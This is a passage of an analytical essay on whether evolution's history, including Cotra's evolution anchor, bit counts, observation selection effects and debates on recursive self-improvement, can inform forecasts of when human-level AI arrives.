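A phone can manage the smallest figure and a large AI data centre can manage 10^19, but the other six are out of reach. The calculation is too uncertain to support a forecast in either direction. The speed limits on selection do not help much, because they apply to natural selection and the savings would come from searching differently.

### Every observer finds that intelligence evolved

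The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not by itself make the assumption shared by both arguments safe, because nobody is around to notice the planets where it didn't. Shulman and Bostrom imagine one world in which most planets with life develop human-level intelligence, and another in which only one in 10^1000 does. Because of this observation selection effect, everyone in either world who looks into the matter finds that evolution produced their own species. Odds of one in 10^1000 amount to about 3,300 bits of luck, which a count of generations on Earth would leave out. In the second world, an engineer who reran Earth's history without that luck would almost certainly get no intelligence.

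How far this weakens the argument depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist in some class. Under the self-indication assumption, their existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Suppose a fair coin determines whether ten people exist (heads) or a thousand (tails), each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone would be in such a room after heads but only one person in 100 after tails, so the self-sampling assumption gives heads a probability of 100/101. Adding the self-indication assumption makes the starting odds 100 to 1 in favour of tails, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The room number then brings the odds back to even.

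The self-indication assumption supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. This support would outweigh almost any biological evidence to the contrary, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will object to drawing so strong a conclusion from so little observation. On the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence does not favour either view, so we have to judge from the details of Earth's history.

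Traits that evolved more than once are useful evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. Our existence guarantees that every necessary step happened in our own ancestry, but not that anything similar happened elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory and tool use, as did crows and elephants on other branches, so the evolution of a capable animal brain from a simple nervous system was probably not a fluke. This evidence doesn't show how likely nervous systems were to evolve in the first place, since all these animals inherited them, or how likely the last step to human abilities was. The absence of a second human-level species is only weak evidence that the last step was unlikely, since the first such species may prevent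 others from evolving.

Timing provides more evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson modelled evolution as a series of hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where n such steps all happen in time, the chance that they finish within a fraction x of the habitable period is

chance = x^n

Intelligence appeared on Earth after roughly 80 per cent of that period, with about a billion years left. The chance of finishing so early is 51 per cent with three hard steps, 21 per cent with seven, about 1 per cent with twenty and one in five billion with a hundred. Earth's history is therefore strong evidence against dozens of hard steps. It also makes more than one such step unlikely in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. But we cannot use the model to infer how hard each step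 was. On a planet where every step happened in time, a step that normally takes a trillion years will have taken about as long as one that normally takes 10 billion.

The selection effect thus defeats the simplest version of the argument, that our existence alone shows intelligence is easy to evolve. The narrower claim that ordinary selection could turn simple nervous systems into brains like a crow's remains fairly plausible. This helps engineers somewhat if they already have a good equivalent of the simple nervous system.

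### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast that compared the growth of computing for AI with several "biological anchors", which are estimates, based on living things, of how much computing human-level AI would need. The evolution anchor is the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the derivation in full. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode, a small worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 operations a second, with 10^21 such animals alive at once. Together they do 10^25 operations a second, so

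10^16 seconds × 10^25 operations per second = 10^41 operations

Cotra's figure is a total number of operations, whereas Shulman and Bostrom gave the speed a computer would need to finish in a year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the corrected lower end of their range is 3 × 10^41 operations, close to Cotra's figure. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both results rest on rough guesses about small animals and on the neuron simulation that needs the least computation.

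Cotra gave this anchor only 10 per cent of the weight in her forecast. Others have used it as an upper limit, reasoning that if every cleverer method fails, developers could still rerun evolution once they had enough computing power. For 10^41 to serve as an upper limit, it would have to be enough computation to make a rerun likely to succeed. But the figure is based on one planet's history, and if Earth was lucky, a single rerun might well fail.

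Natural selection used a great deal of computation for each bit in the human genome. The genome can hold at most 700 megabytes, or 5.6 billion bits, and dividing the anchor by that number gives at least 2 × 10^31 operations in animal brains per bit. Most of those operations had nothing to do with improving human ancestors, and an engineer who can gain a bit with fewer operations has no reason to use so many.

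### Simulating the surroundings

Sempere objects that Cotra counted only the computation done by brains. What a neuron does depends on what the animal sees and touches, so the computer must simulate the animal's surroundings as well. The Go-playing program AlphaGo, for instance, needed a simulated board. Sempere estimates that running the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10^11 operations a second, whereas weather forecasters use a supercomputer 100,000 times as fast to model the atmosphere alone. The simplest adequate simulation lies somewhere between a video game and a full planet, but nobody knows where.

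Cotra had considered the problem and thought that brains would probably still account for most of the computation. Text and code take almost no computation to supply, and networks that play video games use about as much computing as the games themselves. In a discussion of Sempere's post, one participant calculated that adding 4 × 10^24 operations a second to the anchor would barely change its total, and would give every 10-metre square of the Earth's surface about as much computing as a high-end graphics card. Divided among 10^21 worms, however, the same amount is only 4,000 operations a second each. The argument that surroundings add little computation therefore holds if large animals are what matters, but not if every worm needs detailed surroundings.

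Shulman and Bostrom suggested that an artificial world full of reasoning problems would suit the purpose better than a copy of nature. That is plausible, but using such a world weakens the anchor as an upper limit, which is reassuring only because evolution is known to have produced intelligence once, in the natural world. A run in a different world might take less computation, but there would be no such precedent to show that it could work.

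In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt estimated the total by converting the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth into operations. They got 6 × 10^40 operations assuming the efficiency of a human brain, and 2 × 10^40, a fifth of Cotra's figure, assuming that of a whole human body. They consider these cautious upper limits, because most of nature probably processes information less efficiently than a human does.

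The figures look too low to serve as limits. Sunlight supplies the Earth with about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, or 3 × 10^33 joules over 600 million years. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Cotra estimates that it performs 10^15 operations a second. At that efficiency, the sunlight would support about 10^47 operations. Ahuja and Schmidt must have counted only a tiny part of the energy or assumed a far less efficient brain. Their result is better treated as another rough estimate, and a factor of five is minor when the inputs are this uncertain.

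### The anchor and the largest training runs

In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The evolution anchor, at about 10^41 operations, is 200 trillion times larger. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations a second. It would need more than 4 trillion years to reach the anchor. The computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach the anchor in about 20 years, but much of the growth has come from higher spending, which cannot keep rising that fast for that long.

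Better data on training runs would not change this comparison much. Many developers publish no figures, so Epoch AI estimates some models' computation from their test scores, with a typical error of a factor of 2.2. Its figures also cover only the final training run. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, but its whole development probably used more. Even if the true total for some model were 1,000 times the published figure, the anchor would still be 200 billion times larger.

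AI has nevertheless improved much faster than Cotra's forecast implied. Her central date for human-level AI was in the 2050s, which now looks too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that she was close on spending and the price of computing but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, the improvements that let developers get the same result from less computing. She assumed about 30 per cent a year, based mainly on one study of image recognition, while later data gave 200 per cent. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she forecast that effective computing would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

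The choice of anchor mattered much less than the growth rates, which compound. According to the essay, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and a forecast using only the most plausible one, based on a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, would have given almost the same date. Starting from the 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3 in 2020, effective computing reaches Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41 operations (the essay gives it as 10^45) after 32 years at the slower rate and after 17 or 18 at the faster one. This assumes that better algorithms for training language models would speed up a rerun of evolution just as much, which is doubtful.

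According to the evaluation group METR, by November 2026 the best public models succeeded about half the time at tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Developers used perhaps a hundred-trillionth of the computation in the evolution anchor to build these models. The anchor may still be a valid upper limit, but it has had almost no bearing on when capable systems arrived.

### What human text contributes

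An obvious reason training runs could be so much smaller is that language models learn from text by people whose brains natural selection had already built, and who had spent their lives learning from experience and from each other. For a rough comparison, we can use Cotra's figure of 10^15 operations a second for a human brain and assume that about 100 billion people have lived for an average of 30 years.

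| Computation | Operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain over 30 years | 10^24 |
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10^26 |
| All human brains so far | 10^35 |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 |

The people who produced the text did roughly 200 million times as much computation as the largest training run. Most of that computation left no written record, so the table does not show how much computation it would take to rediscover the contents of a library. But a book that reports which bridge designs collapsed gives readers the results of trials they don't have to run.

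Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. On Ord's assumptions of 10^13 tokens and 3 bits per token, the model received 3 × 10^13 bits from its training text, at about 7 × 10^11 operations per bit. That is more than 19 orders of magnitude fewer operations per bit than natural selection needed for the human genome. The genome's bits record which variants survived, which selection had to find out through lives and deaths, while a training run receives text that is already finished. The difference therefore doesn't measure the advantage of gradient descent over natural selection.

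Training on human text uses results that evolution and culture already produced, so the small size of training runs is no evidence that intelligence would be easy to find from scratch. This often doesn't matter for a forecast, because developers can use the existing text. But it matters for abilities that nobody has written down, which a system has to learn from its own trials. The resources this takes depend on the test used to judge those trials.

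### Do returns to optimisation rise?

A different use of evolution's record concerns what happens after machines become capable. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much further improvement a system gets when it uses its intelligence to improve its own intelligence. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, where the crucial number was k, the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron. If each unit of improvement leads to k further units and k is below 1, the total is

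total improvement = 1 / (1 − k)

With k at 0.5, an initial gain ends up doubled, and with k at 0.9 it ends up ten times as large. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Yudkowsky uses the reactor to explain the idea, not as evidence about machines.

He describes three positions. On the first, k is well below 1, because most searches need exponentially more work for each step of progress. A system that puts work w into improving itself then gains only about log(w). If w is a million, the gain is about 14, and reinvesting those 14 units adds almost nothing.

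The second position puts k slightly above 1. The world economy is full of intelligent people who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially without exploding. Machines would speed this growth up gradually as they took over more of the work, and each system would contribute only a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. Hanson's own model of an economy run by emulated human brains predicts that output would double in between a month and a year. The two had already argued the matter at length in essays, which were collected with contributions from colleagues as *The Hanson–Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

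Yudkowsky defends the third position, that k could be far above 1. As evidence from evolution, he notes that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He adds that farming, science and computers all brought gains even though people could not enlarge their own brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the way they learn, whereas a machine could use its gains to do all three.

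Bit counts seriously weaken the first position. A single-step search has logarithmic returns, but cumulative selection can keep adding bits round after round. The effort a search requires therefore grows exponentially only where partial solutions are useless, or where nobody can tell that they are partly right.

Bit counts give much less support to Yudkowsky's own argument. If the two hominid transitions took equally long, the speed limits allowed the same number of bits for both, but the actual gains could have differed. At 20 years per generation and 1 bit per generation, selection could have added up to 100,000 bits in 2 million years, and the true gain might have been 1,000 in one period and 50,000 in the other. Selection on brains may also have become stronger over time, as tools and social life made intelligence more useful. Finally, bits do not measure ability. Even if selection added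 bits at a steady rate, returns would have risen only if each bit added more intelligence than the last, which fossils cannot establish. Yudkowsky calls the short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", though he reaches much the same conclusion in a longer one.

The point about reinvestment does not depend on any of these numbers, and it can now be tested. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This is evidence of returns on reinvestment, and someone who thinks k is well below 1 would not expect them on this scale. It does not yet distinguish between the other two positions. Doing so would require measuring whether the faster research produces a further speed-up, and whether that speed-up is larger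 or smaller than the first.

### Objections to the analogy

Some critics argue that evolution should not inform such forecasts. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) addresses the prediction that an AI system's abilities will suddenly grow much faster than training alone could improve them, as human abilities did once people had culture. Pope's explanation of the human case is that culture preserves some of what people learn, whereas in most species nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies and only genes carry over. A human brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. If culture preserves even a ten-thousandth of this learning, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as natural selection.

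Pope argues that AI developers have no such reserve to release because they put most of their computing into one large training run, rather than running billions of learning steps and then throwing the results away. Pope still thinks very fast progress is possible if AI systems contribute to AI research or collect their own training data, but sees no reason to expect it to resemble human history.

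The figure of 100,000 means little, because it depends on counting one brain update and one generation of selection as equally valuable, which nobody has shown. If an update carried only a thousandth as much useful information, the ratio would fall to about 120. Culture would still be much faster, so Pope's explanation would hold even if the assumption were far off.

A more serious problem is that the explanation may be incomplete. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading. Shulman and Bostrom mention, for example, that crows pass on patterns of tool use, yet crows have not had a technological revolution. Some further difference in brains, or in how much each generation preserves, must have mattered too. Pope's conclusion that evolution is irrelevant requires understanding the mechanism well enough to be sure that AI development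 lacks it, and nobody yet understands it that well.

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, objects to a different part of the comparison. Byrnes doubts that an automatic search will design a machine mind from scratch while its programmers have no idea how it learns. People designed aircraft and the well-known learning algorithms themselves, rather than finding them through such a search. Byrnes prefers an analogy in which the genome corresponds to the code for training a network, a lifetime of learning corresponds to the training, and the engineers who write the code take the place of natural selection.

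Byrnes supports this by counting the bits of information a search can gain. If each candidate must learn about the world from scratch for weeks or months before it can be scored, the search gains only dozens of bits over a project. That is enough to adjust a few settings in an algorithm that people designed, but not to invent a new one. With one pass-or-fail trial a month, ten years yield at most 120 bits. Testing 1,000 candidates side by side and picking the best each month raises this to about 1,200. A 10-kilobyte program contains 80,000 bits, though many different programs might work, so the search would not need to determine every bit.

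The argument is strong as long as trials are slow and proposals are blind, but either condition may not hold. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing, so a small trial can sometimes replace a large one. Language models can also propose sensible changes to code, which provides much of the information that a blind search would have to get from trials. Byrnes also expected that developers would need learning algorithms beyond those behind GPT-3, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that no such change had occurred when it appeared in 2026 and that progress had remained fairly smooth.

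The analogy between genome and code has held up better. People wrote the fairly short programs that train language models, and training fills in the rest. If that analogy is right, a training run should be compared with the 10^24 operations one brain performs over 30 years, not with evolution's 10^41. The largest known run used about 500 times as many operations as the brain.
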